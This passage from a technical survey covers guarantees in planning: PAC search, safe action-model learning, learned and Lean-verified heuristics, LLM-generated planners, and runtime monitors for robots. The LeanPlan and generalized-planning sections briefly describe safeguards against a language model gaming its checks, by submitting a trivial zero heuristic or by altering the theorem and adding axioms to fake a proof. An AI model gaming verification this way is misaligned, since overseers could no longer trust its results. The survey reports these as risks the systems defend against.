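For a ratio of 1.25, accepting 95% confidence cut the work of the search with w = 1.5 by a factor of four. But ordinary weighted A* with w = 1.25 needed only 4% more work than this reduced search and gave a guarantee for every task. For a ratio of 1.1, the probabilistic version was more than twice as slow as the guaranteed one. The probabilistic version was clearly better only for a ratio of 1.5.

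The rule was also stricter than necessary. At 95% confidence, all 100 plans in every row of the table were within the allowed ratio.

One weakness of this rule is that it can stop the search only when a better plan is found. *Search-aware Conditions for Probably Approximately Correct Heuristic Search* (Stern, Felner and Holte, 2012) adds two rules that use information gathered between better plans. The first uses f_min, the lower bound from the frontier. As f_min rises, it rules out the smallest values of h*(s), so the rule counts only the sampled ratios between this bound and the threshold.

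This rule can understate the risk because it doesn't rescale the probabilities that remain after the lower bound excludes some ratios. Suppose 80% of the sampled ratios are below the lower bound, 5% are between the bound and the threshold, and 15% are above the threshold. The rule puts the risk of a bad plan at 5%. But the lower bound excludes the 80%, so the risk for this task is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

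The second rule estimates, for each state on the frontier, the probability that a plan through that state would have a low enough cost to make the current plan unacceptable. It then combines these probabilities. Two states that each carry a 10% risk give a combined risk of 19% if they are independent. The rule assumes the risks aren't negatively correlated, meaning that a low risk at one state doesn't make a high risk at another more likely. It also needs separate samples for states near the goal, where heuristics tend to be more accurate.

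With an allowed ratio of 1.1, w = 1.2 and 95% confidence, the original rule expanded 9,697 states on average, the rule with the lower bound expanded 6,165, and the rule that examines the whole frontier expanded 3,857. All the plans were within the ratio, and in every other setting the success rate was also above the required confidence. The gap in the first rule therefore caused no visible problem on this puzzle, but this isn't evidence about other domains. The journal version, *Probably bounded suboptimal heuristic search* (2019), covers a range of domains and reports that such algorithms are often faster than a state-of-the-art bounded-suboptimal planner.

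### What the 95% refers to

A 95% guarantee from PAC search is an average over tasks, and repeating the search doesn't improve it. If the planner makes no random choices, it returns the same bad plan for the same task every time. The failures may also be concentrated in one kind of task. Suppose 4% of a warehouse robot's tasks involve a blocked aisle, and the heuristic is misleading only for those. The planner could return poor plans for all of them and still meet the guarantee.

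The guarantee also depends on the sample. If blocked aisles become more common after the developers collect the ratios, the true failure rate can exceed δ without any change in the planner's output. And if the developers solve the sample tasks with an action list that lacks the door, the recorded ratios do not reflect R3.

### Conservative action models

The methods so far assume a written description of what each action requires and does. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) considers a planner that has no such description, only records of plans that worked. Each record, or *trajectory*, lists the actions and the complete state before and after each one. The planner isn't allowed to experiment, because a failed action might have unacceptable consequences.

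Their solution is to assume the worst about preconditions. The learned preconditions of an action are all the facts that had the same value every time someone took the action, or in other words the intersection of all the states in which the records show it. The learned effects are all the changes that the records show. For example, suppose the records contain three drives from the dock to the main aisle:

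| Drive | Robot at dock | Lights on | Carrying a parcel | Learned preconditions so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | At dock, lights on, carrying a parcel |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | At dock, lights on |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | At dock |

After two drives, the planner can't use the action in the dark, although the real robot could. The third drive removes this restriction.

Every plan made with the learned model works in the real system. Every true precondition of an action held each time the action succeeded, so the learned model includes it and never allows an action that the real system would reject. The model can miss a true effect only if the fact already had the value that the effect sets before every recorded use of the action. In that case the value is also a learned precondition, so the missing effect would change nothing.

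Stern and Juba call such a model "safe", meaning that its plans run without a failed action and reach the goal. A plan can be safe in this sense and still have a high collision risk.

The drawback is that the learned model loses plans. With no records, it has no actions at all. Stern and Juba therefore bound how often it fails to solve a solvable task. Let |A| be the number of actions, |X| the number of variables that describe a state, and v the largest number of values that any variable can have. They prove that

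m ≥ (2 ln v · |A| / ε) · ( |X| + log₂(2|A| / δ) )

trajectories are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded trajectories, the learned model then solves a new task with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that the new task comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

With 20 actions, 30 two-valued variables and ε = δ = 0.05, the first factor is 2 × 0.693 × 20 / 0.05 ≈ 554.5 and the second is 30 + log₂(800) ≈ 39.6. Their product is about 22,000 trajectories. Dividing δ by 100, for more confidence in the learned model, raises this only to about 25,700 because δ is inside the logarithm. Dividing ε by 100, so that the model covers rarer tasks, raises it to 2.2 million.

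If the recorded plans came from another planner that failed on some solvable tasks, the bound covers only the tasks that other planner could solve.

### Rare actions

The proof assigns half of the allowed failures, ε/2, to new tasks whose plans use an action too rare to learn, and the other half to tasks whose plans use a familiar action in an unfamiliar state. An action counts as rare if it appears in less than a fraction ε/(2|A|) of trajectories. In the example this is 0.05/40, or one trajectory in 800. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will contain actions rarer than this.

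Emergency actions are likely to be below this threshold. Suppose the robot can back out of an aisle through a fire door, and operators use this action in one trajectory out of 100,000. There is about an 80% chance that none of the 22,000 records includes it. If none does, the model doesn't contain the action, and the planner can't use it in any state.

If the records include only one use of the fire door, the learned preconditions include the values of all 30 variables at that moment. The planner can then use the door only when the same state recurs, including the lamps and the positions of other robots. If each irrelevant variable is equally likely to have either value at each use, on average a quarter of them are still preconditions after three uses, and one in 512 after ten. False preconditions therefore disappear quickly unless the action is rare, in which case they may remain for years.

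All of this is consistent with the bound. If emergencies make up one task in 1,000, a model that fails in every emergency can still solve 99.9% of tasks. More ordinary records improve the figure for ordinary tasks much faster than they improve the emergency actions. Recording drills would help more, but the drills would have to cover many states, and they would change the distribution the theorem applies to.

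### Wrong reports that no plan exists

A 5% failure rate on solvable tasks can produce a much higher error rate among the reports of failure. Stern and Juba work this out with Bayes' rule. If a share μ of tasks is solvable, the probability that a task is solvable although the planner found no plan is at most

εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ)

With μ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, this is 0.045/0.145, or about 31%. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 have no solution and the planner may miss a plan for 45 of the other 900, so 45 of its 145 reports of failure could be wrong. Reducing this share to 5% would require an ε of about 0.006, which takes roughly 190,000 trajectories.

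### Losing fewer plans

The original method learns each concrete action separately, so it can't use a record of van 1 driving from A to B to learn about van 2. *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) presents a method that learns general actions, such as "drive any van from x to y", from all the records together. Its bound on the number of trajectories needed doesn't depend on the number of vans or places. On twelve planning competition domains, the new method learned the true model from at most two trajectories.

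The difference from 22,000 is partly because the bound covers the worst case and partly because the benchmarks are easy. In *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, Aineto and Scala (2024) found that plans after the second added almost no new information in four competition domains, so they made the domains harder by giving the actions extra parameters.

Juba and colleagues also prove that, when actions are learned separately, no safe model that fits the same records allows more plans than the one Stern and Juba's method produces. They show that their own method has the same property. A learner that loses fewer plans therefore has to use additional information or accept some risk that actions will fail.

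Aineto and Scala use additional information, namely records of actions that failed. They learn a second, optimistic model, which allows everything that the records don't rule out. It may produce plans that don't work, but it never loses one that does. Used together, the two models give three possible answers:

| Cautious model | Optimistic model | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a plan | Finds a plan | The cautious model's plan works |
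| Has no plan | Has no plan | No plan exists |
| Has no plan | Finds a plan | Unknown, and more records might settle it |

The third row identifies the tasks where caution may have ruled out a plan, which the cautious model alone can't do. In the fire door example, the optimistic model would include a plan through the door as long as the action is on the list, even if nobody has ever recorded it. Both models still assume that the list of actions and facts is complete.

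### What caution costs in practice

*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) shows how much a cautious learner can lose when data is scarce. It covers actions whose effects depend on the situation. For example, wiping a plate cleans it only if the sponge is clean. The paper compares Conditional-SAM, a cautious learner in the tradition of Stern and Juba, with a new method, OHCAM, which keeps several possible models and tries the actions for which their predictions differ most. Each method learned from 100 actions, and the table shows the share of new tasks that each then completed without a failed action.

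| Domain | Conditional-SAM | OHCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 100% | 96% |
| Maintenance | 98% | 100% |
| Miconic | 82% | 100% |
| Briefcase | 60% | 100% |
| CityCar | 10% | 70% |
| Nurikabe | 0% | 96% |

Jewett and colleagues attribute the poor results in the larger domains to Conditional-SAM's strict safety threshold, which needs more data than 100 actions provide. But the two methods also learned from different data. OHCAM chose its own experiments, some of which could fail, a risk that Stern and Juba rule out, while Conditional-SAM had to learn from a fixed set of records, mostly steps from expert plans. OHCAM also doesn't guarantee that its plans will work.

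Cautious learning is also vulnerable to sensor errors. Suppose the robot drives through an open door while a faulty sensor reports it as closed. That one reading removes the true precondition "door open" from the intersection, and later data can't restore it. The planner may then send the robot into a closed door. Errors can also keep a planner from finding plans that exist. Jewett and colleagues tested the methods on a real robot arm with about 5% noise, where one task was to stack magnetic blocks that stick together. OHCAM solved all the test tasks, while Conditional-SAM's model of the blocks didn't yield a plan for any of them.

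## What can be guaranteed when the heuristic or the plans come from a learned model?

A learned model can estimate the remaining cost, choose the next action, write a whole plan, or write the program that lists the available actions. Which guarantees still hold depends on which of these it does. A neural network can guide focal search without weakening the bound on solution cost. When it supplies the heuristic for A*, the optimality proof holds only if the network never overestimates the remaining cost.

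### Why good test results don't prove admissibility

A heuristic is admissible only if it never overestimates the distance to the goal from any state, but a test covers only a sample of states. If a network overestimates the distance for none of 10,000 randomly chosen positions of a Rubik's Cube, we can be 95% confident that it does so for at most 0.03% of all positions. The cube has 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, so the network could still overestimate the distance for more than 10¹⁶ of them.

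A* also doesn't choose states at random, and a single overestimate can change the plan. For example, an estimate of 9 minutes instead of 6 for the main aisle led to R2.

However, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025) prove in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A∗* that the plan's cost exceeds the optimum by at most the largest overestimate on a cheapest path, provided that A* may process a state again when it finds a cheaper way there. Much as in the proof for A*, the frontier state on a cheapest path has an f of at most the optimal cost plus the overestimate, so A* processes that state before accepting a goal that costs more than this sum. In the example, R2 takes 2 minutes longer than R1, which is within the 3-minute overestimate.

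### A bound on the average error

This result leads to a statistical guarantee. For each of N random training tasks, let Ψ be the largest overestimate on a cheapest path. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training tasks,

average excess cost ≤ average Ψ in training + Õ( H · √( (n + log(1/δ)) / N ) )

where n is the number of states, H is an upper limit on Ψ, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that all tasks share one graph and one goal, that every action costs the same, and that future tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Someone also has to know the true costs along the cheapest paths to calculate Ψ.

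The last term is small only if N is much larger than n. With a fixed graph and goal, a task is defined by its start state, so there are fewer than n different tasks. Anyone who could solve that many training tasks could instead store the answer to every task. Sakaue and Oki (2022) had already shown in *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A∗ Search* that if the heuristic can take any value at each state, the complexity term in such bounds grows at least in proportion to n for general measures of A*'s performance. Futuhi and Sturtevant therefore derive other bounds for neural networks, and these depend mainly on the network's size.

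These guarantees concern averages. If plans are 0.01 moves too long on average, one task in 100 could be getting a plan one move too long, or one in 1,000 could be getting a plan ten moves too long.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also trained networks to reproduce pattern databases for the Rubik's Cube, each of which covers only some of the cube's pieces. Their training loss gives credit for any value up to the true one, and the most for the true one, whereas an ordinary loss penalises overestimates and underestimates alike. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

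| Pieces covered | States in the database | Overestimated, ordinary loss | Overestimated, new loss | Number, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 88 million | 0.2% | 0.00003% | About 26 |
| 7 edges | 511 million | 1.4% | 0.002% | About 10,000 |
| 6 edges | 43 million | 9% | 0.009% | About 3,800 |

The paper calls the corner heuristic fully admissible, which doesn't quite fit its rate of overestimating the database value in 26 states per 88 million. Many of these errors may be harmless, because the database itself usually underestimates the cost of solving the whole cube. A program could also easily remove them, making the heuristic admissible, by comparing the network with all 88 million entries and storing a correction for each overestimate. This is possible only because the complete database has already been computed.

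### Subtracting a safety margin

Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, also trains networks to underestimate, then lowers all their estimates by a fixed offset. If the offset is at least the largest overestimate at any state, the lowered estimates are admissible. Since nobody can check every state of a large puzzle, Sahay takes the offset from 10,000 scrambled positions and assumes that they cover the positions the planner will meet.

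The length of the shortest solution is also unknown for these positions, so Sahay uses the number of random moves that scrambled the puzzle instead. This can make the measured overestimate too small, although the paper describes it as conservative. Random moves can cancel out, so the scramble may be longer than the shortest solution. For example, suppose ten random moves leave a puzzle four moves from its solution and the network estimates seven. The network overestimates by three, but the calculation compares seven with ten and finds no overestimate.

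With true costs, the offset would have a modest statistical guarantee. If the 10,000 positions and a new one are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the new one has a larger overestimate than any of the 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,001. But a single search may evaluate thousands of states, and they may not resemble the sample.

The evidence is strongest for the 3 × 3 version of Lights Out, a puzzle with 512 states. Sahay computed every true cost and found no overestimates, whereas a network with ordinary training overestimated 13.5% of the states. Sahay's network had no overestimates even before calibration, so this result doesn't test the offset. Sahay also reports 100% admissibility for the 2 × 2 Rubik's Cube, but checked the estimates against scramble lengths rather than true costs, even though that cube's 3.7 million states are few enough to compute all the true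 costs.

### LeanPlan

A short program is easier to reason about than a neural network, which has too many weights for a simple proof about its estimates. In *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the heuristic as a program, along with a Lean proof that the heuristic is admissible. The model does this once for each *domain*, a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions, such as moving passengers by lift.

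A fixed program first translates the domain's actions into Lean. A coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, then writes the heuristic and the proof, runs the planner on training tasks, and revises its work until it finds no further improvement. A separate controller rejects proofs that add axioms or skip steps. It also requires the planner to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and to expand fewer states on the tasks that both solve. Without this requirement, the agent could submit a heuristic of zero everywhere, which is admissible but gives the search no guidance.

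Admissibility is hard to prove directly because the true remaining cost depends on every possible plan. The agent instead proves two properties that involve only one state or one action at a time:

- **Goal-awareness:** h(s) = 0 for every goal state s.
- **Consistency:** h(s) ≤ c + h(s′) whenever an action of cost c leads from s to s′.

Along any plan, each action lowers the estimate by at most the action's cost, and the estimate ends at zero. So the estimate at the start can't exceed the plan's cost. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, verifies both properties for all states the planner can reach, in tasks of any size.

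Some proofs rely on assumptions that the task format doesn't enforce, for example that no two blocks stand directly on the same block. The agent writes these assumptions as tests, and LeanPlan doesn't use the heuristic on a task that fails one. The tests exposed an error in a competition task, which marked a floor tile as both clear and occupied by a robot.

### The lift heuristic

In the lift domain, each action costs 1. The lift can move directly to any floor, and passengers board and leave one at a time. Let W be the set of passengers still waiting, R the set of passengers riding, and F the set of floors where one of them has to board or leave, excluding the lift's current floor. The heuristic that the agent wrote is

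h = 2|W| + |R| + |F|

A waiting passenger needs two actions, boarding and leaving, and a riding passenger needs one. The lift also has to visit each floor in F at least once.

Suppose the lift is at floor 1. Ann is waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3, and Ben is waiting at floor 3 to go to floor 2.

| Action | Waiting | Riding | F | h | True remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ann, Ben | – | 2, 3 | 4 + 0 + 2 = 6 | 7 |
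| Move to floor 2 | Ann, Ben | – | 3 | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 6 |
| Ann boards | Ben | Ann | 3 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 5 |
| Move to floor 3 | Ben | Ann | 2 | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 4 |
| Ann leaves | Ben | – | 2 | 2 + 0 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| Ben boards | – | Ben | 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Move to floor 2 | – | Ben | – | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Ben leaves | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The first estimate is one too low because the lift has to visit floor 2 twice and F counts it once. No action ever lowers the estimate by more than 1. A move removes at most one floor from F. Boarding turns a waiting passenger into a riding one, which lowers 2|W| + |R| by 1, as does leaving. Neither removes a floor from F, because both happen at the current floor, which F excludes. At a goal, all three sets are empty.

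If the agent had written 3|W| instead of 2|W|, boarding would lower the estimate by 2, so no valid proof of consistency would exist. The heuristic could also overestimate the number of actions needed. With one passenger waiting at the lift's current floor to go to another, it would give 3 + 1 = 4, but boarding, moving and leaving take only three actions.

The arithmetic for boarding takes two lines in Lean. Most of the work is proving that the program's counts change this way after every action in every task that passes the tests.

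### Results on thirteen domains

Pereira and colleagues tested LeanPlan on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition and three new ones that they had kept unpublished so the model couldn't have seen them in training. Each domain had 90 test tasks, and each planner had 300 seconds per task.

| Domain | Solved by Scorpion | Solved by LeanPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 11 | 20 |
| Childsnack | 9 | 16 |
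| Ferry | 19 | 29 |
| Floortile | 20 | 20 |
| Miconic (the lift domain) | 40 | 37 |
| Rovers | 17 | 18 |
| Satellite | 27 | 25 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 30 |
| Spanner | 30 | 72 |
| Transport | 17 | 14 |
| **Competition domains** | **221** | **281** |
| Orrery | 18 | 20 |
| Cisterns | 26 | 25 |
| Qubit Routing | 7 | 22 |
| **New domains** | **51** | **67** |

The agent produced a checked proof for all thirteen domains, taking an average of 70 minutes and costing an average of $17.30 per domain. Much of LeanPlan's lead comes from Spanner, but without that domain it would still be ahead in the competition domains, by 209 tasks to 191. Its advantage was largest on the 595 tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, of which LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion 13. Pereira and colleagues ran the agent only once per domain, so the results don't show how much its heuristics vary between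 runs.

The tests rejected three of the 1,170 tasks, all in Cisterns, and Scorpion solved one of those three. The agent had chosen assumptions that held in every training task but not in all the later ones.

### What LeanPlan doesn't certify

LeanPlan certifies that its plans are optimal, but not that a state is a dead end or that a task has no plan. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so the number B = 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, stands for infinity. The planner discards any state whose estimate reaches B. The proofs show that such a state has no plan with cost below B, but it might have one with cost B or more. When the frontier is empty, LeanPlan therefore reports only that it found no plan.

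For everyday tasks, a plan of a trillion steps is as useless as no plan, but some tasks need plans that long. A version of the binary counter puzzle with 41 switches needs more than 2⁴⁰ actions. The gap also matters to anyone who needs a proof that a state is unreachable. In Spanner, a worker walks a one-way path and collects spanners, each of which can tighten one nut. The heuristic discards states in which too few spanners remain. Pereira and colleagues attribute LeanPlan's large lead in Spanner to this test, but the proofs don't certify that the discarded states are dead ends.

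The proofs also don't cover Lean's compiler or the program that reads the task file, and LeanPlan handles only actions of equal cost.

### Programs that solve a whole domain

A language model can also write a program that produces plans without a search. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write such programs in Lean and prove that they solve every valid task in a domain. In the Spanner domain, the program collects every spanner on the way to the gate and then tightens each nut with a different one.

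The model produced a valid proof for 12 of 13 domains. The exception was Transport, where the program solved all the easy and medium competition tasks but the model couldn't prove that it always works. The model started from strategies that earlier work had found. The user has to define which tasks count as valid, and the theorem applies only to those. In Spanner, for example, a valid task has at least as many spanners as nuts. The theorem also doesn't show that the plans are good, so it complements LeanPlan, which guarantees optimal plans but may run out of time before it finds one.

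Stein and colleagues also guard against false proofs, because a language model may change the theorem it is supposed to prove or add an axiom that makes it trivial. Their system checks that the original theorem is still there word for word, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and rebuilds the proof from scratch.

Without a proof, there can be a trade-off between completeness and speed. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of program written by language models. A *policy* chooses one action in each state and never backtracks, so it can miss a plan. A heuristic guides greedy best-first search, which is complete on finite tasks as long as the heuristic doesn't rule out a plan by wrongly marking a state as a dead end. To prevent that, the planner replaces every infinite estimate with a large number.

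Of 900 competition tasks, the policies solved 563 and the complete search solved 397. The policies solved all 90 tasks in each of six domains, but none in Floortile or Sokoban. Some of their plans in Transport cost about 100 times as much as those of an established planner. The total rose to 630 when each domain used either the policy alone or a search that combined policy and heuristic, chosen using small training tasks.

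### Models that propose plans

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a generate-and-check design in which a language model proposes a plan and separate programs called critics check it. If a critic finds a fault, such as an unmet precondition, the system adds the criticism to the prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when a plan passes every check or the budget runs out.

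*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) explains that the system is sound if its critics are sound, but complete only if the model can generate all the relevant candidates. The critics can check only the plans the model writes, so if the budget runs out before one passes, the system has neither a plan nor a proof that none exists. The model's own judgment is a poor substitute for that proof. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1 gave incoherent plans for most of the unsolvable tasks. Newer models plan much better, and Pereira and colleagues describe recent ones as competitive with classical planners, but they add that the plans still need external validation.

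Critics can also reject plans that would work. In the warehouse, a language model might suggest R3, the route through the door missing from the action list, because the list doesn't restrict what the model writes. A validator that uses the original list would reject this route. R3 would become available only if the rejection prompted somebody to correct the list.

### Models that write the search space

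In *Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes two functions before the search starts. The *successor function* lists the states that one action can reach from a given state, and the *goal test* recognises solutions. An ordinary search algorithm then does the planning. This method solved every task in four sets of problems with only a few calls to the model, although a human expert had to help correct the code.

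In *Automating Thought of Search*, Cao, Katz and colleagues replace the expert's feedback with automatic tests. They call a successor function sound if every state it lists is a real successor, and complete if it lists all of them. If the successor function and the goal test are both sound and complete, an ordinary search keeps its usual guarantees. If they are only sound, the solutions are still valid, but the search may miss some.

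One of their examples is the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. From 1, 1, 4 and 6, adding 1 and 6 gives 1, 4 and 7. In one example of the feedback, the successor function has missed this state and nine others, and the system sends the list back to the model for correction. This completeness test is optional and covers only a few states with known successors, so passing it doesn't show that the function is complete for other states.

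A model that proposes plans may find a plan on its 50th attempt that it missed on the first 49. But if a successor function omits an action, more search time won't find the plans that need that action, as in the missing door example.

### Coverage and repeated sampling

The *coverage* of a model on a task is the probability p that it gives to good answers, here to plans that pass every check. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

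1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

To make this chance at least 1 − γ, the system needs

k ≥ ln γ / ln(1 − p)

attempts, which is about 3/p for a 95% chance, as with random samples in a narrow passage.

Long plans make p small. If a model gets each of 40 steps right with probability 0.9, the whole plan is right with a probability of about 1.5%, and it takes about 200 attempts to have a 95% chance of a correct plan. At 0.8 per step, it takes about 22,500. Feedback from critics can raise p from one attempt to the next, so the formula is only a rough guide to a generate-and-check loop. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the small model GPT-4o-mini reached 97% on one set of tasks with 50 checked iterations.

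If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough. This can happen by design, because many systems sample only from the most likely next words, which gives every other continuation a probability of exactly zero. A user can't tell by sampling whether p is zero or just small. After 1,000 failures, the user can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.3%.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, can raise the success rate of a single attempt while lowering coverage on some tasks. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks:

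| Model | p on task A | p on task B | Average success, 1 attempt | Average success, 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 16% | 98% |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 45% | 51% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more tasks when both had many attempts. In *ProRL*, however, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for longer and on more varied tasks, and it did better than the original over a wide range of attempt counts. It also solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it had. The effect seems to depend on the training. Both papers used mainly mathematics, code and other reasoning problems, so they are only indirect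 evidence about plans.

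## Can a runtime monitor keep an incomplete planner safe?

A planner that misses solutions, or sometimes proposes dangerous actions, can still control a robot safely if another program, called a *runtime monitor*, checks each action before the robot takes it. If a check fails, the monitor switches to a *fallback*, a sequence of pre-checked actions that brings the robot to a safe state or keeps it in one. This guarantee covers the robot's safety but not the quality of its plans, so a robot that stays parked all day satisfies it.

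### The Simplex architecture

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which Danbing Seto, Lui Sha and colleagues published in 1998. It consists of an untrusted planner, a monitor, a trusted fallback controller, and a switch that gives control to either the planner or the fallback. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that the safety proof doesn't get harder as the planner becomes more complex, and that engineers don't have to redo it when they change the planner. This makes the design attractive for learned planners. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) presents the architecture as a complement to tests and proofs before deployment, because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

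The monitor must check more than whether the next state breaks a rule, because a state can break no rule and still make a later violation unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

Some monitors simulate the planner's next few actions and switch to the fallback if they predict a collision. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail. In its example, the planner's action leads to a collision-free state from which both the planner and the fallback cause a collision. Simulating one more step would catch this case, but the monitor could still miss an unavoidable collision beyond the new limit. The monitor therefore has to check that the fallback can still avoid a collision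 from the next state.

### The proof

The safety proof shows by induction that, at every step, the monitor has a stored fallback that is safe from the current state under every disturbance the model allows.

- **Start:** The monitor has a checked fallback before the planner takes control.
- **Accepted action:** The monitor accepts an action only if it has checked a fallback from every state the action could lead to. That fallback replaces the stored one.
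- **Rejected action:** The robot takes the first action of the stored fallback. The remaining actions are safe from the next state because the monitor has already checked the whole sequence. When the sequence runs out, the robot repeats its last action, such as standing still.

In both cases the next state is safe and the monitor again has a checked fallback, so the robot stays safe at every step. The proof doesn't depend on how the planner behaves, so it holds even if the planner prunes too much, runs out of time or proposes actions at random.

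### An accepted and a rejected action

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving down the main aisle towards a stack of boxes. Every second, it can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per second or keep it the same, and it then travels at the new speed for that second. The fallback is to lower the speed every second until the robot stops. From 3 metres per second, the robot travels 2 + 1 = 3 metres before stopping, and from 2 metres per second it travels 1 metre.

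The robot is 7 metres from the boxes and moving at 2 metres per second, so it has a valid fallback. The planner makes two proposals in a row:

| Proposal | Distance left afterwards | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up to 3 metres per second | 7 − 3 = 4 metres | 3 metres | Accept |
| Stay at 3 metres per second | 4 − 3 = 1 metre | 3 metres | Reject |

After the rejection, the robot brakes and stops 1 metre from the boxes. The rejected action wouldn't have caused a collision within that second, but it would have left the robot 1 metre from the boxes with a speed of at least 2 metres per second for the next second. The robot would then have hit them whatever it did.

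### Black-box Simplex

The original architecture requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback controller works, which is difficult for systems with complicated motion. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) removes this requirement. In this design, an untrusted program proposes a sequence that starts with the planner's action and continues with a fallback. The monitor checks this particular sequence by simulating it or, if the outcome is uncertain, by calculating all the states it could lead to. If the sequence fails the check, the robot continues with the stored fallback.

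Miller and colleagues classify this design as safe only if, in addition, the fallback controller can recover from every safe state. The induction proof doesn't need that condition, because it requires only one checked sequence from the current state.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in simulation. Twelve robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The monitor rejected the proposed sequence ten times, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other.

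In a second experiment, groups of simulated F-16 aircraft flew towards each other across a circle. The fallback program used neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Earlier analyses had mostly covered two aircraft at a time. The monitor required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, black-box Simplex |
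|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but caused large detours. The monitor intervened less, so the aircraft stayed closer to their direct routes. These few scenarios illustrate the design, but the case for its safety depends on the proof.

### Shields

A *shield* is a table or rule, computed before operation, that lists the allowed actions in each state. According to Miller and colleagues, an action is allowed if it leads to a state from which the robot can guarantee safety. The computation treats the task as a game against the environment, so a state counts as safe only if the robot can stay safe whatever the environment does.

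In the example with the boxes, suppose the distance can be 0 to 7 whole metres, where 0 means just short of touching the boxes, and the speed can be 0 to 3 metres per second. This gives 32 states. The program repeatedly removes states from which every action leads to a collision or to a state it has already removed:

| Round | States removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Speed 3 at 0 or 1 metre, speed 2 at 0 metres | Even braking causes a collision |
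| 2 | Speed 3 at 2 metres | Braking leads to speed 2 at 0 metres |
| 3 | None | The computation ends |

The shield allows any action that leads to one of the 28 remaining states. At 4 metres and speed 3, it allows braking but not staying at speed 3, which would lead to a state removed in round 1.

Unlike a monitor that tests one fallback, a shield computed this way doesn't miss any safe response in the model. But the computation can be very large. Each forklift with 20 possible positions and 4 speeds multiplies the number of states by 80, so five of them raise it from 32 to about 105 billion. The program must also recompute the shield if the model changes.

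### Safe real-time search

A *real-time planner* has a fixed amount of time to choose each action, so it often has to act before it has found a complete plan. LSS-LRTA*, for example, searches a limited number of states around the robot, moves towards the most promising one and updates its heuristic. It can lead the robot into a dead end just beyond the states it has searched.

Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, address this with SafeRTS, which builds the search for a fallback into the planner. The user supplies a test that recognises some safe states, such as standing still, and a second heuristic that estimates the distance to the nearest safe state. SafeRTS then alternates between two searches:

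1. It looks for the goal in the same way as A*, at first for ten states.
2. It takes the most promising frontier state and searches for a path from there to a safe state, with the same limit.
3. If it finds such a path, it records the states along it as having a fallback and resets the limit to ten. Otherwise it doubles the limit.
4. When the time for this decision runs out, it moves the robot towards a promising state that has a fallback. If it has found none, the robot stays where it is, if it can.

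Cserna and colleagues prove that a version of SafeRTS keeps the robot safe and eventually gets it to the goal. The proof assumes, among other things, that the start is safe, that the robot can wait in any safe state and that it can reach the goal from every safe state. They also prove that no real-time planner can be safe in every domain. Suppose a planner can examine k states before it has to choose between two corridors that look identical for k + 1 states. One leads to the goal and the other to a dead end. Whatever rule the planner uses to choose, it will choose wrongly in some version of the task.

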